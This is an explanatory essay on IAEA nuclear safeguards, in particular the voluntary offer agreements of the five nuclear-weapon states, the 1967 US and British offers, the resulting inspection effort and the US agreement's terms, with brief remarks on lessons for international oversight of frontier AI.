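# Military exemptions in nuclear safeguards and what they suggest for oversight of frontier AI

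## What nuclear safeguards check and which states must accept them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that outsiders use to check that nuclear material is used only as declared or permitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them in almost every country. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It does not require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All five have still opened some civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, on terms that keep their weapons programmes out of view.

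Great powers may negotiate similar terms for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, if they ever accept outside inspection of their civilian systems but exempt their military ones. The usefulness of such an agreement would depend on what inspectors can count and what the agreement allows them to conclude from the count. Both are fairly well settled for nuclear safeguards.

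### Why reactor material can become bomb material

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for either use. Enriching natural uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, according to the standard formula for separation work and assuming that the enrichment plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.

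Iran is the current example. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67%. By the time of the American strikes in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, an AFP report published by Space War.

Plutonium forms in any uranium-fuelled reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. In spent fuel, the radioactivity of the surrounding waste makes it hard to handle. Once a reprocessing plant has chemically separated the plutonium, the operator can use it in fresh reactor fuel or supply it for weapons. The IAEA's safeguards rules of 1968, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe the peaceful technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. Inspectors can therefore learn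 only a limited amount from the type of plant and have to track the material.

### How inspectors keep track of it

The IAEA compares safeguards inspections to auditing a bank. The state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and each plant keeps its own records. Inspectors check the declaration against those records, then confirm that the material is physically there.

That last step takes several kinds of measurement. Inspectors count and weigh items. They hold radiation detectors to closed containers to check that the contents match the label, and sometimes to measure the amount. They also take small samples for the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, in Austria, where chemists measure the uranium or plutonium far more precisely. On other visits, they compare the building with the state's design information and wipe surfaces to collect dust. The state would have to explain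 even a few particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that it says makes only reactor fuel.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. Once an inspector has measured a container and sealed it, an intact seal at the next visit means the earlier measurement is still valid. Cameras record whether anyone moved anything. For 2025 the IAEA reported nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Most of the information the IAEA uses comes from the inspected state. Inspectors use independent measurements to check the state's account of its holdings, not to replace it.

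Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA sets its effort by the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, because that material needs further enrichment first. Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven significant quantities.

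The significant quantity is a planning number that the IAEA uses to set how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can divert that much material between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains why it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often describe it. The figure includes an allowance for processing losses, and it is not a critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore thinks money and politics are obstacles. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, enough plutonium for a weapon could go missing despite a clean inspection record.

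### Article III and its unequal duties

Article III.1 of the NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all source material (natural or depleted uranium, and thorium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The requirement covers activities in the state's territory and anywhere else under its control. The safeguards are meant to verify that the state keeps its treaty promise not to use nuclear energy for weapons.

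The second paragraph of Article III binds every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material there. Article III therefore restricts nuclear-weapon states' exports but does not require them to accept inspections.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties meet that definition and 186 do not, according to *Legally bound*, Liou's 2022 guide to the IAEA's agreements. The five promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others get them. They do not promise to keep their own material out of weapons, so inspectors in Britain or China have no such promise to verify. Inspections differ because the parties made different promises, and more inspectors or better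 instruments would not change that.

Nearly all the states required to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA now have one in force. The IAEA counted three without one in June 2025. The EU (2026) told the agency's Board of Governors that Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force. That would leave only Equatorial Guinea.

### Three kinds of agreement

Article III requires **comprehensive safeguards agreements**, which the IAEA had in force with 182 states at the end of 2024. They follow a model that the IAEA's Board approved in 1971, and Finland's was the first, in 1972. Each state must declare all its nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to check that the declaration is correct and complete.

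Checking completeness is the hard part because it means looking for things that nobody has declared. Most of these states have therefore also accepted an Additional Protocol, a further agreement based on a 1997 model. According to Liou, the protocol lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and ask about fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Without it, the IAEA does not think it can give credible assurance that a state has no hidden programme.

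Even a comprehensive agreement has a military exemption, because it covers only peaceful activities and the NPT forbids only nuclear explosives. Under an arrangement with the IAEA, a state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Australia is consulting the IAEA about such an arrangement, as the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

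**Item-specific agreements** are older than the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, still have them. These agreements cover only the material, plants and equipment that they name, often because a foreign supplier insisted, so a state can still run a weapons plant next door to a safeguarded one. The state pledges not to use the named items for any military purpose, including submarines, which is a broader pledge than the NPT's. Under the 1968 rules in the NPT Briefing Book, plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor also comes under safeguards. If the IAEA agrees, the state can remove a batch from safeguards by substituting an equivalent amount of the same element.

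**Voluntary offer agreements** are the kind that the five nuclear-weapon states have. The United States and Britain made the first offers in 1967, largely to answer complaints that inspection would burden only the other countries' industries. The choice of what to inspect has two stages. The state draws up a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects from it the few where it will apply safeguards. The five may also pick which measures of the Additional Protocol they accept, whereas a state with a comprehensive agreement that signs the protocol must take all of them. (In the European Union a second inspectorate, that of the European Atomic Energy Community or Euratom, works under its own treaty.)

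Few facilities pass both stages. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports ten across all five countries, and a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) gives the same number for 2024. For comparison, inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024.

In choosing among eligible plants, the IAEA considers whether another agreement requires the state to accept inspection there, whether inspectors could try out new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save money later. Measuring and sealing a shipment in the exporting country, for example, can be cheaper than starting afresh in the country that receives it. None of these considerations concerns detecting diversion by the nuclear-weapon state itself. The IAEA's planning for the five nuclear-weapon states is also limited to mapping the ways material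 could leave the safeguarded plants, whereas for a country with a comprehensive agreement, its analysts map the plausible ways that country could acquire weapons material.

### One stock account under two agreements

The main legal difference between comprehensive and voluntary offer agreements is what counts as a violation. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA verifies that nobody has *diverted* material to nuclear weapons or other explosives. Under a voluntary offer agreement, it verifies that the state has not *withdrawn* material from safeguards except as the agreement allows.

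Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium in sealed cans, receives 30 kg and ships out 20 kg. The books should then show a closing stock of 110 kg, and the inspector comes to measure it.

| What the inspector finds | Under a comprehensive agreement | Under a voluntary offer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 110 kg in the store; the 20 kg went to a civilian fuel plant | No sign of diversion | No sign of undeclared withdrawal |
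| 110 kg in the store; the state reports that the 20 kg went to a weapons plant | Diversion, and a breach of the agreement | A lawful withdrawal, if the agreement allows that use and the state followed the procedure |
| 102 kg in the store, with no paper to explain the gap | One significant quantity is missing and may have gone to a weapon; the state must explain | One significant quantity may have left without notice; the state must explain |

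The inspector weighs the material, uses seals and calculates the balance in the same way in both columns. The alarm in the bottom row is also the same. The two agreements differ only in the middle row, in where the state may lawfully send the 20 kg. The material balance there is perfect in both cases.

The top row also doesn't show whether inspectors can confirm that the 20 kg reached the fuel plant. In a country with a comprehensive agreement they can, because the plant is under safeguards too, and they can start the next account from there. In a nuclear-weapon state the plant may not be among the selected facilities, and then inspectors can't follow the material once it leaves the store. A nearby military reactor could also make another 500 kg of plutonium without changing any figure in the example.

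In a plant that handles powders and solutions, the measured stock never quite matches the books. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the measured closing stock. Inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error would explain. If 1,000 kg of plutonium passes through a plant in a year, a 1% measurement error is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. This is one reason the cameras, seals and design checks matter so much at such plants, whichever kind of agreement applies.

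### What the IAEA concludes about the five

Each year the IAEA reports its findings to its Board of Governors in a Safeguards Statement. The statement for 2025 went to the Board in June 2026, and Australia asked for it to be published. In their remarks on the year's report, Australia and the EU focused on Iran and did not mention the voluntary offer agreements. The agency could not draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several plants.

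For 2024, the IAEA concluded in a single sentence that safeguarded material in the selected facilities of the five nuclear-weapon states "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for" in each state's agreement. This conclusion hardly changes from year to year.

In that sentence, "selected facilities" means the ten or so that passed both stages of selection. The conclusion covers only the material at those facilities to which the IAEA actually applied safeguards. Because of the "or", the conclusion is true whether the material stayed in civilian use or was withdrawn from safeguards as permitted.

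The agency's other conclusions for the same year are stronger. For 75 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For most of the rest, it could conclude this only about *declared* material. Even for India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, it concluded that the items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities, with no mention of withdrawal.

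The background to the IAEA's statement for 2023 records that France, Russia and Britain withdrew no material from their selected facilities that year, which implies that China, the United States or both did. The conclusion does not give the amounts or purposes of the withdrawals, so readers cannot tell whether the material went to a weapons programme or to a civilian plant that the IAEA had not selected.

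## Why the United States and Britain offered their civilian plants in 1967

The IAEA can conclude little about the five nuclear-weapon states partly because the first voluntary offers had a commercial purpose. The United States and Britain offered access to their civilian plants because their industrial competitors objected to a treaty under which only the competitors would be inspected. Both countries already had the bomb, so inspections weren't needed to find out whether they were building one.

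### What the competitors feared

Before the NPT, safeguards applied mostly to exports, so when a supplier sold a reactor, inspectors checked that reactor. By the mid-1960s, several industrial countries without nuclear weapons could build plants with little foreign help. According to a history the IAEA published in 1987, this is why safeguards had to cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear work. The heaviest burden would therefore fall on the countries with the largest civilian industries.

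In 1967 Japan and the five members of the European Community that had no nuclear weapons, West Germany and Italy among them, opposed the draft rule. According to a history of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency* by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they expected inspections to interfere with the efficient running of their plants. They also feared that inspectors with access to the buildings and records would learn industrial and trade secrets. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, von Baeckmann (1988), then an adviser to the IAEA's head of safeguards, adds that they were concerned about the direct cost of safeguards and about keeping the terms of companies' contracts confidential.

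To measure its stock for the inspectors, a company that makes reactor fuel, for example, may have to stop part of the production line, clean out the equipment and weigh what it finds. It also has to keep accounts in a form the IAEA can use and hand over information about the plant's design. An American rival that does none of this could offer a lower price or earlier delivery. In enrichment, the design of the machines is valuable, and an IAEA inspector might come from a country whose companies would like to have it.

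These complaints were about competitive disadvantage. Inspection would not change who won orders if every manufacturer bore the same burden. The objectors could therefore accept it if American and British companies were inspected too, which did not require access to anyone's weapons programme.

### Why the treaty has no such clause

The simplest remedy was a treaty provision for inspecting the nuclear-weapon states' civilian plants, but negotiators tried and failed to draft one. By late 1967, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty's acceptance by the main industrial countries without nuclear weapons.

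The Bureau does not say who blocked the clause, but the Soviet Union's position would have been enough to block it. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors in its own plants, even civilian ones, but it wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany because it regarded Euratom's inspections as its members checking themselves. When the American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, the article on safeguards was still blank.

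There was also a reasonable argument against the clause. The nuclear-weapon states were making no promise about their own material, so inspectors in an American power station would have had no violation to look for.

President Johnson could offer to open American plants to inspection without Soviet consent, which a treaty clause would have required. The Soviet Union did not match the offer in 1967 and had no such agreement of its own with the IAEA until 1985. This probably mattered less to West Germany and Japan because Soviet suppliers hardly competed with their companies for orders in Western markets. An AI agreement would be harder in this respect because American and Chinese developers both sell abroad, so a third country that had to admit inspectors would want both the United States and China to admit them too.

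### The two offers

Johnson made his offer on 2 December 1967, in a speech for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained fission reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards it was unwilling to accept itself. Once the treaty's safeguards were in operation, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Presidents Nixon and Ford later renewed the offer.

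Two days after the speech, Britain's Minister of State for Foreign Affairs told the House of Commons that Britain would offer an opportunity for similar safeguards, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". This exclusion was looser than Johnson's because it required only that the government have a national security reason, rather than a direct connection between the activity and national security. The difference did not last, since the later British and American agreements, as von Baeckmann describes them, both cover everything except activities of direct national security significance.

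Neither statement named an outside body that would decide what counted as national security. The American government kept sole authority over which of its plants were eligible. Johnson's comparison with other countries was therefore true only of the inspections. The treaty would require safeguards at a West German plant, while an American plant would be under them because Washington had put it on a list.

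The offers also placed no immediate obligations on the two governments, because both would take effect only once safeguards were operating in the countries without nuclear weapons. The British agreement came into force in August 1978 and the American one in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech.

Still, the offers had some substance. American companies would have to admit foreign inspectors to commercial plants, which the NPT did not require. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation notes that the American offer could achieve its purpose only if the IAEA used the same procedures in an American plant as in a similar plant elsewhere. Less strict inspections would not have shown West German manufacturers that their rivals faced the same burden.

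### Whether the offers brought countries into the treaty

The United States and Britain almost certainly made the offer to encourage other countries to join the NPT, by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The preamble to the British agreement states this aim, and the American preamble uses nearly the same words. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants in the United States, still gives this as the reason for carrying out the American agreement.

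The effect of the offers is harder to establish. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls them instrumental in winning over key industrial countries and reports that West Germany, Japan and others publicly stressed the offers' importance. Von Baeckmann has no doubt that inspection in the nuclear-weapon states significantly helped make safeguards acceptable elsewhere. As an example, he cites paragraph 18 of the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty in November 1969.

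This is respectable evidence, but it comes from interested parties. The Bureau belongs to the government that made the larger offer, and von Baeckmann worked for the agency that carried out the inspections. The West German declaration is better evidence because it comes from a government that had objected. But a government that had already decided to sign would have had good reason to point to a concession, even if only to answer critics at home. Neither the Bureau nor von Baeckmann quotes the private discussions in Bonn or Tokyo, where ministers would have weighed the offers against other pressures. Both countries relied on American military protection and bought American enriched uranium.

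The Euratom countries ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, according to the IAEA's history. No inspector had yet visited an American or British plant under the offers. These countries may have trusted the promise, or they may have cared more about the model for safeguards agreements that governments had agreed on by 1971, which dealt with their fears directly. Under the model, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study the drawings on the state's own premises.

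Most likely, the offers removed an objection that was holding up the treaty in the winter of 1967–68, and the terms of the model agreement then made ratification possible. If so, the offers were important but would not have been enough by themselves.

The offers also had little effect on countries whose objections were not commercial. Von Baeckmann admitted in 1988 that the spread of safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities had stagnated over the previous ten years. The IAEA counted 53 countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status that had significant nuclear activities under safeguards agreements at the end of 1986. In 11 of them the agreements did not cover every plant, and six of the 11 could produce plutonium or enriched uranium. India, for example, objected to the treaty's division of the world into states with and without nuclear weapons, which inspections of American reactors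 did not change.

### The cost problem of 1970–71

Soon after the NPT came into force in March 1970, the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee to advise on the agreements the treaty required. Nearly 50 governments took part, and by March 1971 they had finished the detailed provisions. One of the hardest questions was how to pay for safeguards.

In 1970 the IAEA had only about 40 inspectors, who carried out 172 inspections at 90 facilities, and its safeguards department spent about $1 million. The NPT was going to multiply this work with or without the American and British offers. The Committee then recognised that the two countries would have as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting them all would double the safeguards budget.

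That would soon have been a large sum. By 1980 the department had 120 inspectors and was spending $18 million a year, nearly all of it outside the nuclear-weapon states. All members of the IAEA contribute to its budget, so the countries that had complained about the cost of safeguards would have helped pay for inspections of their competitors. They would have got very little extra security for the money. Von Baeckmann, who defended inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, conceded that they do not contribute directly to non-proliferation.

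Australia led a group of countries without nuclear weapons that proposed a cheaper arrangement. The IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and could do less at the others. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal.

The three governments' support is good evidence of what they had wanted from the offers. A West German fuel manufacturer had much more reason to care whether inspectors were visiting its American rival's newest plant than whether they were visiting an old reactor that supplied electricity to a single American city. If the governments had mainly wanted to monitor weapons material, they would have chosen the plants that held the most plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

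Australia and several others also thought that every eligible facility should carry some of the burden, even without routine inspections. In later consultations, governments considered having the plants that were not routinely inspected submit design information, keep accounts and send reports to the IAEA. The IAEA feared that this paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so the American agreement let the agency choose which of these plants would have to report. In September 1976 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA would follow the Australian criteria when it chose American plants for full inspection.

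The two offers had shrunk considerably before the first inspection. The reductions came from the countries the offers were meant to satisfy and from the inspectorate itself, without the United States or Britain having to ask for them.

### How much inspection followed

Planners at the time suggested putting between a fifth and a third as much effort into safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states as full safeguards at all their civilian plants would require. According to von Baeckmann, the IAEA never reached even a fifth. In 1986 it used about 900 inspector-days in the nuclear-weapon states and about 7,400 in the rest of the world.

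The 900 days fell short of the target. The Committee's comparison in 1970 implied that full inspection of the offered plants would take as much effort as inspecting everyone else. If that was still true in 1986, the target for that year was roughly 1,500 to 2,500 days, and the 900 days were about an eighth of the full effort. This is only a rough estimate, because both groups of countries had built many more plants since 1970.

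The 900 days covered nine sites in four countries, since France and the Soviet Union had agreements by then and China did not. In the United States, inspectors went to a fuel fabrication plant and two power reactors. In Britain, they went to a centrifuge enrichment plant, a spent fuel pond and a plutonium store. The other sites were a spent fuel pond at a French reprocessing plant, a Soviet power reactor and a Soviet research reactor.

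Some of these choices fitted Australia's criteria well, particularly the British enrichment plant and the American fuel plant. But most of the effort in the nuclear-weapon states went to facilities the IAEA had selected because of obligations under other agreements, so well under 900 days served the original purpose of sharing the commercial burden.

The inspectorate did get some technical benefit. At the British enrichment plant, it developed a yes-or-no test for whether the uranium gas in a pipe is highly enriched. The IAEA also used the newer plants to train inspectors.

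In 1985, the conference that reviews the NPT every five years recommended studying whether safeguards could practically and affordably extend to more civilian plants in the nuclear-weapon states. The number of sites inspected in those states has barely changed since, from nine in 1986 to ten in 2024, although China has joined in the meantime.

Figures for inspection effort are harder to find than figures for facilities. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, as noted on the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. A restricted report by the IAEA (2019), later posted on a law blog, gives the 2018 numbers. No more recent breakdown seems to be public.

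| | 1986 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states with agreements in force | 4 | 5 |
| Facilities under inspection | 9 | 11, from 417 eligible |
| Field effort in these states | About 900 inspector-days | 747.5 calendar-days |
| Share of field effort worldwide | About 11% | About 6% |

The two columns count days differently. The modern figure includes travel and rest, which inspector-days leave out, so the time spent in plants fell by more than the table suggests. The shares are easier to compare, and the nuclear-weapon states' share fell by almost half.

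The IAEA gives serious attention to the few plants it selects. The eleven facilities in 2018 averaged 68 calendar-days each, while percentages in the same report imply an average below 20 for facilities elsewhere. The selected plants also held a lot of nuclear material. The five states had 17% of all the material under IAEA safeguards, measured in significant quantities, including 10,917 significant quantities of plutonium that was not in spent fuel, or about 87 tonnes.

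Safeguards in the five states cost €4.6 million that year, 4% of the total the IAEA allocated to individual countries. The agency spent the same amount on India, Israel and Pakistan, which had about a ninth as much material under safeguards, and €17 million on Iran alone. This is partly because sealed plutonium in a store needs fewer visits than a plant processing it. The IAEA also has more reason to spend money where a missing can of plutonium might mean a new nuclear-weapon state.

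American companies now carry little of the burden that Johnson offered to share. The NRC says that the IAEA has historically selected only a small number of American facilities. Hiroshima for Peace's list of facilities under safeguards in 2020 includes enrichment plants in Britain, France and China and a French fuel fabrication plant, which are the kinds of plant that Australia had in mind. The only American entry is a storage facility.

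## How the United States agreement works

The American agreement with the IAEA dates from November 1977 and came into force on 9 December 1980. Most of its 90 articles copy the model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, so the records, reports and measurements are largely the same. The drafters changed the articles on what inspectors may see and what the United States may do with its material. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they did so mainly because President Johnson's offer had put no limits on how the United States used nuclear material.

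### Who lists and who selects

Under Article 1, the United States lets the IAEA apply safeguards in all facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". This exclusion is slightly wider than Johnson's because it covers whole facilities associated with such activities, not just the activities themselves. If a plant made civilian fuel in one building and naval fuel in the next, the United States could keep the whole plant off the list.

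The United States may add facilities to the eligible list or remove them "as it deems appropriate". The IAEA cannot add one. The agreement defines 19 terms, including "batch" and "adjustment", but not "direct national security significance".

American officials therefore decide case by case what the phrase means. The Senate's consent to the agreement in July 1980 included an understanding that the President would set up a body of the interested departments to manage it. The State Department chairs this body. According to *The voluntary safeguards offer of the United States* (Houck, 1985), an account of the early years from inside the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Department of Defense joined the steering group when the group decided on changes to the list.

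Even so, the list had more than 200 facilities in December 1980 and about 250 by 1985. It included every commercial power reactor, the plants that made their fuel, and about 80 research reactors and similar installations.

The important omission was the gaseous diffusion plants, which the government left out because of their national security role. They also enriched uranium for commercial reactors, in competition with European suppliers. Enrichment was the kind of internationally sensitive industry that Australia and its supporters had wanted inspectors to concentrate on, so the exclusion removed much of what the offer was supposed to open to inspection. In the 1990s, however, the government was working to bring the plants under safeguards.

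The IAEA may select any or all of the listed facilities but does not have to select any particular one. The United States cannot veto a selection, but under Article 2 the IAEA's choices must not favour one American company over another in a similar position.

Article 3 requires the IAEA to use the same procedures it uses at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States may object to individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the ones it accepts. If repeated refusals obstruct the inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the IAEA's Board.

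### How the United States can take material out

Suppose a selected plant holds 50 tonnes of enriched uranium and the government wants five of them for a military purpose. Article 12 requires it to notify the IAEA before the material leaves for a place that is not on the list. Safeguards on the five tonnes end when the material leaves. The United States does not have to give a reason or wait for approval, and the article sets no minimum period of notice.

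If the five tonnes are going to another eligible plant, Article 12 does not require advance notice. The shipment appears in the first plant's next report of stock changes. But safeguards on the material stop in this case too, unless the IAEA has also selected the second plant.

The United States can also remove a whole facility from the list under Article 34. If inspectors are working there, it must tell the IAEA in advance the date of the removal and the quantity and composition of the material inside. It can skip the advance notice in "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define.

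The IAEA would normally know how much the United States had withdrawn, but other governments might not. Article 5 bars the IAEA from passing on what it learns, except for specific information that the Board and the responsible staff need. The IAEA can publish summary figures on the safeguarded material only if the Board decides to and the United States agrees. This helps explain why the IAEA's annual conclusion mentions withdrawals without giving amounts.

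The Board can still find the United States in breach, for example if officials moved material without notice. Either side can ask to revise the agreement so that it keeps serving its original purpose, and if they cannot agree on the changes, either can end it on six months' notice. Otherwise, the agreement lasts as long as the United States is a party to the NPT.

### Plants that report without routine inspection

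A protocol to the agreement creates a second, lighter tier of safeguards, which came out of the argument over cost in 1970–71. A plant that the IAEA selects under the protocol submits its design information, keeps accounts in the required form and reports its stocks and shipments. Inspectors may visit to check the design information, with at least a week's notice, but they make no routine inspections and so do not measure the uranium.

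The IAEA therefore receives complete accounting records from these plants but has no routine way to audit them. It can still compare them with the records of trading partners. If an American plant reports shipping 20 tonnes of uranium to Japan and the Japanese buyer reports receiving 19, one of the reports is wrong. Houck says the IAEA had constant trouble matching such reports. In 1984 American officials went through the unmatched transfers one by one with each trading partner and sent the missing data to the agency.

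The protocol was also meant to prepare plants for inspection. Governments had expected the IAEA to select a plant under the protocol first and move it to the inspection tier later, when the agency would already have its design information. The first selections did not follow that order, but by the end of 1984 every American plant making fuel for commercial power reactors was in one of the two tiers.

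### One fuel plant from listing to rotation

The first fuel plant to go through the whole process was Exxon Nuclear's in Richland, Washington, which made fuel assemblies for about 40 power reactors. Being on the list required almost nothing of the company, because the special reporting rules apply only after selection. Houck found that few operators of listed plants understood safeguards or had prepared for them.

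The IAEA selected the plant in February 1981, together with two power reactors, Rancho Seco in California and Trojan in Oregon. It chose these reactors partly because they were in the same region, which made travel easier for the inspectors.

After a plant is selected, the company fills in a long questionnaire on the plant's layout and the route that material takes through it. The American government and the IAEA use the answers to negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out how safeguards will work in that plant. The NRC then makes the attachment binding on the company by writing it into the plant's licence.

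The agreement calls for every effort to finish this within 90 days. At Richland it took about a year, and inspectors made the ad hoc visits that the agreement allows in the meantime. Houck blames slow procedure more than real disagreement: the IAEA would send a draft, the Americans would propose changes, and nobody had set a date to discuss the next version.

The delay could be much longer. The IAEA chose the San Onofre 2 reactor in California on 1 July 1983. *Proposed License Condition, Safeguards SER Input and Up-to-Date Facility Attachment* (Crutchfield, 1985) shows that the reactor's facility attachment was not ready until June 1985. The next group of plants took over early in 1986, so the attachment can have applied for only a few months.

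The journalist Wolf watched an inspection at Richland in December 1981 and described it in *Diversions and Alarms* (1982). Two inspectors, a Spaniard and a Greek, came for three days to check whether the company's figure for its stock of low-enriched uranium, more than 200,000 kg, was accurate to within 2,000 kg. At an enrichment of 3.75%, 2,000 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity.

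Uranium passes through a fuel plant in several forms, and the inspectors had a method for each:

- Uranium arrives as uranium hexafluoride in heavy cylinders. Inspectors checked the weight with load cells and the enrichment with a radiation detector, after measuring the thickness of the cylinder wall with ultrasound.
- The plant turns it into oxide powder. Inspectors watched the operator weigh the powder, tested its enrichment and took samples for the IAEA's laboratory.
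- Workers press the powder into pellets, which inspectors weighed and sampled, and load the pellets into rods, which they checked with the operator's own scanner.
- For finished fuel assemblies, they used a ring of neutron detectors that fits around the assembly and measures its fissile content.

They checked a random sample of each form, since measuring everything would have taken too long.

Once a year the company counted its whole stock and the inspectors verified the result. The count began just before the normal weekend stoppage. As the staff finished each area, they gave the inspectors its list. The inspectors worked through the evenings and the weekend so that production could restart on time.

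The annual check at Richland took about 34 inspector-days. Shorter visits, roughly every two and a half months, took about five days each, which brought the total to around 50 days a year. The agreement caps inspections of this kind of plant at 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for every "effective kilogram", a unit that multiplies the weight of the uranium by the square of its enrichment. If Richland's 200,000 kg averaged 3% enrichment, it held 200,000 × 0.03² = 180 effective kilograms. The cap was then at least 100 + (0.4 × 180) = 172 days, more than three times what the IAEA used.

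The reactors needed less inspection, with Rancho Seco taking 20 inspector-days a year and Trojan 25. Trojan took more partly because its owner kept some records at the company's headquarters. In total, the IAEA spent nearly 100 inspector-days a year in the United States.

Exxon estimated that the inspections cost 0.1% as much as making the fuel. An Exxon manager had earlier told Wolf that the figure might fall to 0.15%, when some European suppliers were complaining of costs of up to 10%. These figures alone can't explain such a large gap between Exxon and the European suppliers. The suppliers had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and Exxon had put unusual effort into making the visits efficient.

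Exxon's final report, *Documentation and analysis of IAEA safeguards implementation*, covers 12 inspections between March 1981 and November 1983 and describes them as "not overly burdensome". The company wrote it under contract to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted the agreement to succeed, but as an operator it had little reason to understate the burden on itself.

In November 1983 the IAEA stopped inspecting Richland and moved it to the reporting tier. The IAEA changed plants about every two years because inspecting one company indefinitely, but not its competitors, would have broken the rule against favouring firms. *Safeguards implementation at US facilities during 1986 and 1987* names the third group of plants.

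| Start of safeguards | Fuel plant | Power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| February 1981 | Exxon Nuclear, Washington | Rancho Seco, California; Trojan, Oregon |
| July 1983 | Combustion Engineering, Connecticut | Arkansas 2; San Onofre 2, California |
| Early 1986 | Westinghouse, South Carolina | Salem 1, New Jersey; Turkey Point 4, Florida |

The second group had a technical advantage over the first. Combustion Engineering made the fuel for both reactors, so inspectors could check it at the factory and again on arrival.

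Rotation was fair to the companies, but it would be a poor way to detect diversion. Once inspectors leave, nobody independently checks what happens to the stock, and inspectors who return years later have to start again with a new measurement. Leaving a fuel plant uninspected for years would be a serious gap in a country that had promised not to build weapons, but it mattered less in the United States because the government could lawfully withdraw the uranium anyway.

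The Richland plant now belongs to Framatome, a French company. It is still on the list, and it still reports to the IAEA.

### Two kilograms of plutonium and the suspension clause

Some American material was already under safeguards in 1980 because of older agreements, usually connected with trade. To avoid running two systems side by side, Article 22 suspends safeguards under the older agreements while the new one is in force. The suspension applies only if the material under safeguards is always at least equivalent, in amount and composition, to what the older agreements would have covered.

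The clause limits the IAEA's freedom to choose facilities. An agreement with Japan had put about 2 kg of plutonium in the United States under safeguards. Before suspending that agreement, the IAEA had to make sure the new one covered at least as much, so in August 1981 it selected a small plutonium store at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. An inspector went there twice a year, usually for a day. The United States later shipped the plutonium abroad, and the IAEA dropped the store in October 1984.

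Two kilograms is a quarter of a significant quantity. Based on risk alone, there was little reason to inspect the store while reactors with far more plutonium in their spent fuel went uninspected. But unlike Johnson's offer, Japan's agreement had created an obligation. A partner that wants lasting inspection of particular material inside a nuclear-weapon state is better off writing it into a supply contract or treaty than relying on the IAEA to select it.

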